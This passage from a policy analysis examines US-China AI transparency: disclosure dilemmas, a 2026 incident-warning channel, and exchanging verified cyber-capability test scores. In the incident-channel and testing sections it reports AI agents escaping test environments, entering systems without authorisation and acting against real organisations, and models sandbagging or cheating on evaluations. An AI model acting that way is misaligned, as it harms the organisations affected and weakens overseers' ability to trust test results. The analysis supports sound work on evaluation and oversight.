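The weakness of marking military systems is that an unmarked system could still be military, because a state with a secret military programme would leave the mark off. Auditors would then have to examine supposedly civilian systems, which would bring back the trade-off that the cartel was supposed to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe also say that the cartel can work only if being first to AGI brings no overwhelming advantage. If leaders believe that it does, as they would in the preventive attacks that Mueller fears, the cartel would fail when it was most needed. It might still be useful for drones and missiles, where misreading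 a weapon could start a fight.

### Whether to disclose when the rival may not

Kreps calls disclosure a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by staying secret whatever the other does, though both would do better if both disclosed than if neither did. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a *trust dilemma* (another name for the stag hunt), in which each side would rather cooperate as long as the other does. In the table, the first number in each pair is A's payoff and the second is B's. Kreps gives no numbers, so those for the prisoner's dilemma are invented.

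| | Prisoner's dilemma (cooperating means disclosing) | Trust dilemma (cooperating means not building superintelligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| Only A cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| Only B cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Neither cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A gets 5 instead of 3 by staying secret if B discloses, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. In the trust dilemma, A gets 2 instead of 10 by racing if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races, so A races only if it thinks B probably will. If *q* is the probability that B cooperates, A should cooperate when 10*q* is greater than 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

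The result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10, which reflects their view that a race could bring war, the loss of control over AI, or the end of democracy in the winning country. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, A would need to be at least 50% sure of B. They also describe a government that would race despite the danger, because it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system but a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the government does not.

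The two games also differ in what the players decide. Katzke and Futerman's players choose whether to build superintelligence. A government could sincerely want nobody to build it and still prefer to see its rival's data centres without showing its own, so Kreps's prisoner's dilemma usually describes a single disclosure better.

A country can benefit from disclosing first, because it may suffer if a rival misjudges it. In the previous section's example, a harmless project that was certain to be attacked cut that risk to 30% by disclosing, whether or not the rival disclosed anything in return. A government that thinks its rival is close to panic may therefore have reason to go first.

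Small steps also help within the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states choose each year whether to disclose, and each stops for good once the other stops. With the numbers in the table, disclosing is then the better choice for any state that values a payoff next year at more than half of the same payoff this year. But this works only if each side can tell when the other has stopped disclosing or started to lie.

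### What leaders and followers want to hide

The games treat the two sides as identical, but the United States and China are not. A country that is behind may be hiding weakness. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty, which feared in 1932 that inspectors would find stocks of war material at "a dangerously low level", a risk it considered tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had also promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers worried that inspections would show the French how little the promise was worth.

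A country that is ahead has more reason to protect its methods. When American officials negotiated over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, they first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. They then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American factories, where they could learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, so they decided they couldn't accept their own proposal.

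An American AI laboratory would probably lose more from publishing a training log, because a competitor could copy what made the run efficient. China might lose more from publishing its chip total. A low total would reassure Americans who feared a surprise, but it might also persuade them that their chip export restrictions were working and should be tightened. Exchanging the same kind of information is therefore not necessarily fair, and negotiators might make more progress by exchanging different kinds, such as Chinese chip totals for American test results.

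Daley describes another reason for the leader to refuse. If a large enough lead would become permanent, the leader has no incentive to give advance warning, because that would give the follower a chance to respond. He thinks an exchange of warnings is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead would last. Many governments may well be in that position, but a leader whose model is far better than its rival's would be harder to persuade.

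### Ways to reveal less

The superpowers eventually solved their problem with the missile factories by having inspections reveal less detail. American officials designed a sensor for the exit of a single factory. It would show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type, but not the technical details of permitted missiles. The officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The treaty that followed in 1987 also ended inspections after a set period, which limited how much either side could learn.

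A government could treat AI in the same way by reporting only that it has between 100,000 and 200,000 advanced chips, or whether a training run passed an agreed size. Daley warns that a series of even coarse figures may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images, electricity use and hiring. The rival can also store the figures and analyse them later with better AI. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes how technology that makes it easier to monitor an agreement may also make espionage easier. Reporting on fixed dates instead of after each run would reveal less about a laboratory's pace.

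Delaying disclosure protects some secrets better than others. A training method loses much of its value once competitors have found something as good, so a two-year-old log might be fairly safe to share, but the location of a data centre is as useful to a saboteur after two years as it was at the start. Delay also makes warnings much less useful. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run is of little use after the developer has finished the model and copied it.

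A trusted intermediary could see everything and tell the rival only whether the discloser had kept its word. Coe and Vaynman think this would eliminate the trade-off if both sides trusted the intermediary to be fair and keep secrets. The CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq is a reason to doubt such an intermediary. But states have accepted such risks before. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviets would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry. They also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm West Germany was not building a bomb, which gave Moscow less reason to attack. An AI intermediary would need stronger protection than the IAEA, because a spy inside it might obtain the methods of every laboratory it visited.

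The most ambitious approach is *privacy-preserving verification*, which proves a claim about data or code without revealing either. A developer might prove that a run stayed below a certain size without revealing anything else about it. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what a monitor collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that such a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

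Even with a perfect proof, governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, but neither side based its number on seismology. The comprehensive ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year excluded underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar dispute over AI, in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, its rival's doubts grow, and politicians who dislike the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks.

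### Five disclosures compared

An invented case shows how the candidates for disclosure differ. A Chinese developer has 150,000 advanced chips in three data centres and is training a new model in one of them. During a test, an earlier model copied itself to a server abroad before staff shut it down. Beijing is considering what to tell Washington. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Disclosure | What Washington would learn | What Beijing would give away | How Washington could check it |
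|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident notice** | **A lot, if it comes within hours.** The strange network traffic was an accident and not an attack. | **Little**, if the notice leaves out technical details. It does suggest that the model is advanced. | **With difficulty.** Analysts can look for the traffic, but can't easily confirm the cause. |
| **Test score** | **Something.** The score shows what the tested model can do, but not what a better unreleased one can. | **Little to a moderate amount.** It shows how far the developer is ahead or behind. | **Easily if the model is public**, by repeating the test. Otherwise testers need access to it. |
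| **Chip total** | **Something.** It gives a rough limit on the size of a run, but does not show how well the developer uses its chips. | **A moderate amount.** A low total would expose a shortage. | **Partly**, by comparing it with purchases, power use and chips on site. Hidden chips are the problem. |
| **Site location** | **Little**, if satellites have already found the building. | **A lot**, if it shows a saboteur which building is training the new model. | **Easily** for the building itself, but much less so for what happens inside. |
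| **Training log** | **A lot.** It shows how large the run was and what kind of work the chips did. | **A great deal.** It could expose methods, bottlenecks and military work. | **With difficulty.** Washington would need proof that the log is genuine and covers every relevant run. |

A chip count can be accurate at every declared site and still be misleading if there is an undeclared one. The IAEA checks that nuclear declarations are complete as well as correct, and the framework in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on that practice. For a chip total, completeness is harder to verify than correctness, because counting the chips at declared sites doesn't show whether other sites exist.

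Beijing would also have to consider the disclosures together. If it published the total and the three locations, American analysts could use each building's electricity supply to estimate how many chips it held, and then decide which building to disable. The total alone would help them much less.

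## Opening a channel for incident warnings

The United States and China have agreed to only one transparency step, the incident notice, which is a prompt warning that an AI system has gone wrong. In September 2026, they announced a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Each government devoted only one sentence of its announcement to the channel, so most of the design is still open.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

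Fudan University traces official AI talks between the United States and China to a November 2023 summit in San Francisco. Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A newsletter article from May 2026, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva talks with producing that agreement. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

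President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI, but China gave no details of what the talks would cover. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He also said that talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to start.

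On 20 September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks, and their teams also discussed AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Less than two weeks earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their outputs, an accusation China called groundless.

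Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) then announced a dialogue on AI and the incident channel. According to the Chinese text, the two armed forces will also conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

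Bessent described the dialogue more fully on 10 November, in a speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is much closer to what Kreps proposed than the purpose Bessent gave in May, which was to keep models away from terrorists. That earlier goal doesn't require either government to understand the other's AI programme.

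Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip export rules. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's account contains nothing about military decisions, the dialogue or the channel.

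The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone choosing a single target. In the second, "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which might not cover even a cyberattack on a power station. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

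It is unclear from public reports whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described it as due that month. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and a tariff truce as unfinished business for that meeting, but does not list AI.

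### What each government has put in writing

Most of what the public knows about the channel comes from Bessent. The two governments' own texts commit them to much less.

| | White House fact sheet (September) | Chinese government texts | Bessent's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" | "Superintelligence" or "SI" |
| **Next exchange** | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" | The Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue |
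| **Incident channel** | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" | For serious incidents |
| **Testing of models** | Only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" | Only an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" | The two sides should exchange best practices |
| **Humans in military decisions** | Published before the Shenzhen meeting | Xi: AI should always remain under human control | Agreed by both presidents in Shenzhen |

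The terminology could cause confusion about which incidents the channel covers. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports the White House's statement that both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, while most researchers use it for AI far beyond human ability. Under the researchers' definition, almost nothing that has gone wrong so far would count as an "SI incident".

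It would also be hard to hold Beijing to a promise that only an American official has described. If Chinese forces let an AI system start an operation, Beijing could say that it had endorsed human control only in general terms.

The two governments also differ over where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese spokesperson wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI. An alert system between the two countries could probably work despite this disagreement, because each can warn the other without going through the UN.

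### An American agent in a Chinese port

In October, the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian wrote in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US-China AI dialogue in November discuss?") that the two sides still had to settle which incidents to report through the channel, how quickly, what information to share and what would happen if one of them failed to report. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the November talks would take up specifics. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that there was still no public information on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should follow one.

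A hypothetical case shows why these details matter. An American company is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, in a hacking exercise. The agent escapes the test environment and enters a Chinese port's scheduling computers, and the cranes stop. Similar incidents have already happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

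The Chinese engineers see hostile traffic from American servers, while the company sees a test that went wrong. If the two governments define an incident by its cause, such as a loss of human control, it may take days to establish whether this is one. They could instead define it by what has visibly happened, which is that a system from one country is acting without permission in the other's networks. That definition would apply within hours.

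**Threshold.** The two countries could report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into ports, power grids, hospitals or military systems, but only serious damage elsewhere. If every stray agent required a notice, officials would soon stop reading them, and a notice required only after deaths or great damage would arrive in the middle of a crisis. The two sides would have to write the list of what to report together. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, wants both countries to share incident reports but says China would not accept a framework that the United States had defined alone.

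The company involved will probably know about an incident before the American government does. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, considers the absence of private companies a key gap in the plan. The company needs a legal duty to report incidents and a government office to report them to, and that office needs a Chinese counterpart it can reach at any hour. Both offices need interpreters and people who understand the technology. The US Treasury negotiated the channel, but a finance ministry is not an obvious choice to handle a cyber emergency.

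Lawyers at the company will want to be certain before anyone admits fault to a foreign government, so the reporting deadline should run from when staff first suspect that the agent has escaped. Staff might have six hours to send a first notice with whatever they know, and three days to send a fuller account.

Under the agreed reply, the Chinese office confirms that it has received the notice and describes what is happening at the port. Beijing then holds off retaliation for a set period, perhaps a day, while the Americans shut the agent down. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so they could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

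### Telling an accident from an attack

The hardest requirement to meet is a way for Beijing to tell whether the warning is true. The channel as announced doesn't let Beijing verify claims, so a government that had attacked the port on purpose could use it to call the attack an accident.

A warning is still worth something if an honest government is more likely to send one than an attacker is. Suppose Chinese officials begin by thinking that an accident and an attack are equally likely. After an accident, they would expect a timely warning with probability 0.8. After an attack, they would expect a false warning with probability 0.4. By Bayes' rule, a warning lowers the probability of an attack from 0.5 to

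(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33.

If attackers were as likely to send such a message as honest governments, it would change nothing.

The Americans can make their warning harder to fake by listing every machine the agent has entered, including some that the Chinese have not found, and explaining how to remove the agent. Chinese engineers could check the list, and an attacker who sent it would lose access to the network. If this cuts the chance of a false warning to 0.05, the probability of an attack falls to about 0.06. Sending the list works best early on, because an attacker whom the Chinese have already caught has little access left to lose.

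Such a list would also show how the agent got in and how capable it was, so the details that make the warning believable are the ones Washington would most want to keep secret. As in Ding's model, a rival that sees proof of a dangerous capability could also learn that it is behind.

A channel also makes the absence of a warning evidence of an attack. With the original numbers, if no warning arrives, Beijing's estimate of the probability of an attack rises from 0.5 to 0.75, because it would have expected to hear about an accident. Without a channel, Beijing could infer very little from silence. If a company is slow to notice that its own agent has escaped, an accident could therefore look like an attack, so a badly run channel could be worse than none.

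The effect of a warning also depends on the starting suspicion. Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks. If a Chinese agent shut down an American port, officials in Washington might start with a suspicion of 0.8, and a bare warning from Beijing would lower it only to 0.67.

### Calls that nobody answered

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have likened the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up that link, which carried text rather than speech, in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Soviet leaders that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were only going to investigate. Moscow had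 some means of checking this because Soviet warships were shadowing the American fleet. Chinese officials watching an AI agent move through a port's computers would have much less evidence for checking an American message.

American experience with China has been worse. After American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined.

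Two cases cannot show how often such calls fail, since successful calls attract less attention. But in both, the United States had just destroyed something Chinese, and Beijing may have thought that taking the call would look like accepting the American explanation. It would be in the same position if an American agent had shut down a Chinese port. The new channel would be more likely to work if a duty officer could accept a notice without a minister's approval, and if both sides agreed in advance that accepting a notice did not mean believing it.

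### Whether a habit of contact is worth having anyway

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote *Before the first AI crisis* for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organisation, just after the September summit. The paper argues, in the words of its full title, that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". On this view, the channel is useful even before anyone can verify the messages sent through it.

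Experts disagree about whether the two sides must trust each other before they can set up a warning channel. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only that both sides recognise their shared vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, expects substance only after they have built mutual trust. Sun seems right about simple alerts, because a government can benefit from hearing a rival's explanation even if it doubts it. Chen's view fits more revealing warnings better, since a government sharing a list of compromised machines needs some confidence about how the other side will use it.

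*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, marks that show where content came from, joint testing to find models' faults, crisis exercises, and shared datasets and tests. They favoured small measures like these because governments can adopt them voluntarily, with few parties, and can change or abandon them easily. Small measures can also grow into formal rules.

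Shoker and colleagues also argue that states can coordinate on safety without giving away advances in performance, because safety and performance are separate lines of research. This holds for a method of testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but less well for incidents, because an agent that breaks into a port shows considerable skill as well as a safety failure.

A hotline has to work within hours, while a shared record of incidents becomes useful over months or years. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notices there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks are changing. Reports of minor incidents could also make later warnings more credible, because Beijing could investigate each report afterwards and estimate how often American warnings are true, a rate the example above had to assume. But a government could report twenty small incidents honestly so that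 its rival would believe a false warning about a large one.

There is some evidence that talks can lead to agreements. The nuclear agreement of November 2024 came six months after the Geneva talks. But official contact on AI risks then stopped for two years, so regular contact can easily lapse. The new dialogue also began alongside trade talks, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it.

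American supporters of talks have made one argument that may put Beijing off. In July, former officials told the *South China Morning Post* that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's AI advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Beijing is unlikely to be candid in a channel it regards as a way for Washington to gather intelligence.

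Exercises would require much less disclosure. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warned before the May summit that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposed that the two countries rehearse AI emergencies together or in parallel. They could begin with an invented incident and an unannounced test message every month. Neither would have to disclose anything about a real model, and both would find out whether anyone answers and how long a reply takes.

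## Sharing test results that a rival can believe

Emergency exercises would show two governments whether their calls get answered, but not what each other's models can do. They could learn some of that by exchanging test results. Developers already publish scores for most of the models they sell, so this step would reveal fewer secrets than most other steps. It would go further than the exchange Bessent described in November, which covers only testing practice.

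A score records how often one model completed one set of tasks under one set of conditions. A foreign government that sees several scores over time can estimate how capable a country's models are and how fast they are improving, but the scores don't show what the country intends to do with the models or how many copies it can run.

High scores are also stronger evidence than low ones. If a model breaks into a test network, it clearly has the skill to do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or its testers may have stopped it too early or given it poor tools. This is a problem for a disclosure meant to calm a rival, because the scores that would calm the rival are mostly low.

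### From a weak network to a hardened one

The most informative tests so far come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, often before release. It builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets in taking them over without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

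AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Two OpenAI models solved it even though, unlike the earlier networks, it contained no weak path for them to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
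| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 (Chinese) | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 that finished |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 attempts. A Chinese official might reasonably worry more about the price than the success rate.

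The same official would need to know how AISI ran the test. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict ordinary users, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Without these details, an official who saw "12 out of 12" would overestimate the danger to a well-defended company.

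### Setting up an exchange

If Washington and Beijing agreed to exchange test results twice a year, they would first have to choose a capability that one of them fears, such as cyber attack, weapons design or automated AI research. Cyber attack is the easiest to test together, because each side can build a practice network without exposing a real one. Tests of weapons design are harder to share because the questions and model answers may themselves be dangerous. Automated research is what Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter, but the tests for it are less developed, and one like PostTrainBench covers only part of the work. The governments could therefore have good evidence about cyber attack but poor evidence about automated research, the capability most likely to provoke sabotage.

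Next they agree on tasks and scoring. Each side could write half the tasks and define success in advance, for example as reading a particular file on the last machine. The tasks have to stay secret until the test, or a developer could train its model on them. But each side also needs to know that the other didn't swap in easier or harder tasks at the last minute. To show this, both could publish a cryptographic hash of their tasks beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and it doesn't reveal the file's contents.

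Two governments could test the same model honestly and reach very different conclusions if they gave it different token budgets. Tokens are the fragments of words that models work in, and testers usually cap how many a model may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of a human expert's work to about 14. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

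The same token limit also costs some developers more than others. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost of a 100-million-token run as about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two governments should therefore agree on several token budgets, state what each costs, and report whether the score was still rising at the largest. They also need to agree on the tools, including the software that lets a model run programs and keep notes.

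Then they must decide who runs the test. A rival has little reason to trust a developer that tests its own model, and the developer will not want to hand that model to the rival. AISI has the skills, but Beijing may not consider it neutral because Britain is an American ally. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an alternative called confidential computing, which some recent chips support. The developer supplies a private model, the tester supplies private tasks, and both inspect the code that runs the model on the tasks. Neither learns anything about the other's contribution except the final result. The board doubts that this would withstand attacks from every state, and also suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

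In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly propose a data centre that both sides have verified. They think a system for checking compliance with rules on AI development and use in data centres is possible within a few years, if governments make a serious effort. A first exchange of scores would probably have to rely instead on a human tester both sides can tolerate.

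Whoever hosts the test also has to contain the model. In July 2026, AISI ran a cyber test with internet access and the developers' filters turned off, and the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. If a Chinese model did this during a test in the United States, the two governments would have to explain the incident.

Finally, the two sides publish a coarse result, such as whether a model passed an agreed level. Most tests are too small to support an exact score anyway.

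### How precise a score can be

If a model has a true success rate *p* and attempts *n* independent tasks, the 95% interval around its score is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 tasks and a success rate of 50%, the square root is 0.05, so the interval is plus or minus 9.8 points. A model that scores 50% could have a true success rate of about 40% to 60%.

Comparing two models is even harder, because both scores are uncertain. If each model attempts its own set of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has an interval of about 14 points either way, so a rise from 50% to 60% could be due to chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of five points, testers would need roughly 1,600 tasks for each model. They would need fewer if both models attempted the same tasks, because an unusually easy set would then raise both scores. AISI has 96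 short cyber tasks in total. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder describes as within the margin of error.

The network tests involve even fewer attempts. Three successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, so Claude Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 successes to 6 could be chance. Its first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true rate above about 74%, far above GPT-5.6 Sol's zero.

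Tests of this size can therefore reveal a large jump but not a small advance. They are less useful if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances.

The arithmetic also affects where governments should set the line for a coarse result. If they set it at 60% on a test of 100 tasks, a model with a true rate of 50% would pass by luck only about 3% of the time, but one with a true rate of exactly 60% would fail nearly half the time. They should choose a line that current models are either well below or well above.

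Scores also go out of date. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI recounts its February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, the best models would handle tasks 2.4 times as long after six months. Later models beat the trend, so an annual exchange of scores would be too slow.

### When governments test a rival's models

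The United States already tests Chinese models without asking Beijing. Several leading Chinese developers release their models' weights, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, can run the models on its own chips. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used tasks that were not public. CAISI chose the benchmarks before seeing any results and controlled the software and token budgets to keep the comparison fair. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its own setup wasn't lowering the model's scores.

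To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises above difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. On a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, the American one should succeed about 93% of the time.

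CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months, and AISI's short cyber tasks implied five. These estimates can differ without anyone lying, because the three sets of tasks measure different things. An official who sees only one estimate could badly misjudge the race, so a disclosure that reports a lead in months should name the tasks behind it.

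The two institutes agreed more closely about another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. In both CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and AISI's short tasks, its cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released four months before it. On the longer network tests, AISI found it closer to a model released almost seven months before it. Agreement between separate testers is more convincing than either result alone, though Beijing might object that the testers come from allied countries.

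In July, the institutes worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and published it a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model, before the planned release of its weights. One test had 41 tasks, each asking the model to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's engine into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. With so few tasks, the interval around 32% could extend by as much as 14 points either way, so this alone does not show that Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2. The best American models were much more clearly ahead of Kimi K3, gaining full control in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

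The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the institutes could run, so they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from that single benchmark. Testers will often face such limits when they don't control the computers that run the model. They may also hesitate to run secret tasks on a rival's servers, where the developer could read the tasks.

Friendly governments cooperate more closely. British and American testers jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in 2024. An international network of AI institutes has also run joint tests, including an exercise in July 2025 that AISI describes as testing methods for evaluating agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber attacks. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practices. China was not a founding member of the network, so this work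 has produced methods that rivals could borrow but little evidence that they would accept each other's results.

The two countries also have different access to each other's models. American officials can study Chinese open-weight models with every safeguard removed, while Chinese officials can usually study American models only through public services that restrict what the models will do. Washington would therefore gain little from scores for models it can already download, and more from results for Chinese models that nobody outside their developers has seen.

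### How scores mislead

Leaked tasks are the most familiar problem. If the tasks or their solutions appear in a model's training data, the model may remember answers that it could not have worked out. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reports that OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench, the browser test used for Kimi K3, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of that drop may be because the new tasks are harder. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on a public software test but by 34 on one that CAISI had kept private. The remedy is to write new tasks for each round and retire them afterwards, which is a lot of work if a single network takes five months to build.

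Testers may also fail at *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full ability. AISI admits that it made no special effort to get the best out of the Chinese models it tested, and so probably underestimated them slightly. Better software alone can raise a result considerably, as the PostTrainBench scores showed. A developer that wants its model to look harmless has an incentive not to make these improvements. The two governments could give the rival's engineers, or a neutral team, a fixed period to improve the test setup, and then use the highest score anyone obtained as the result.

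A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or perform worse than it could. Testers can make tasks resemble ordinary work, look for suspicious patterns of failure and read the records of what the model did. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting underperformance, but a rival should treat a clean result from any of them as evidence, not proof. Testers can also use the records to detect cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model examined sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts.

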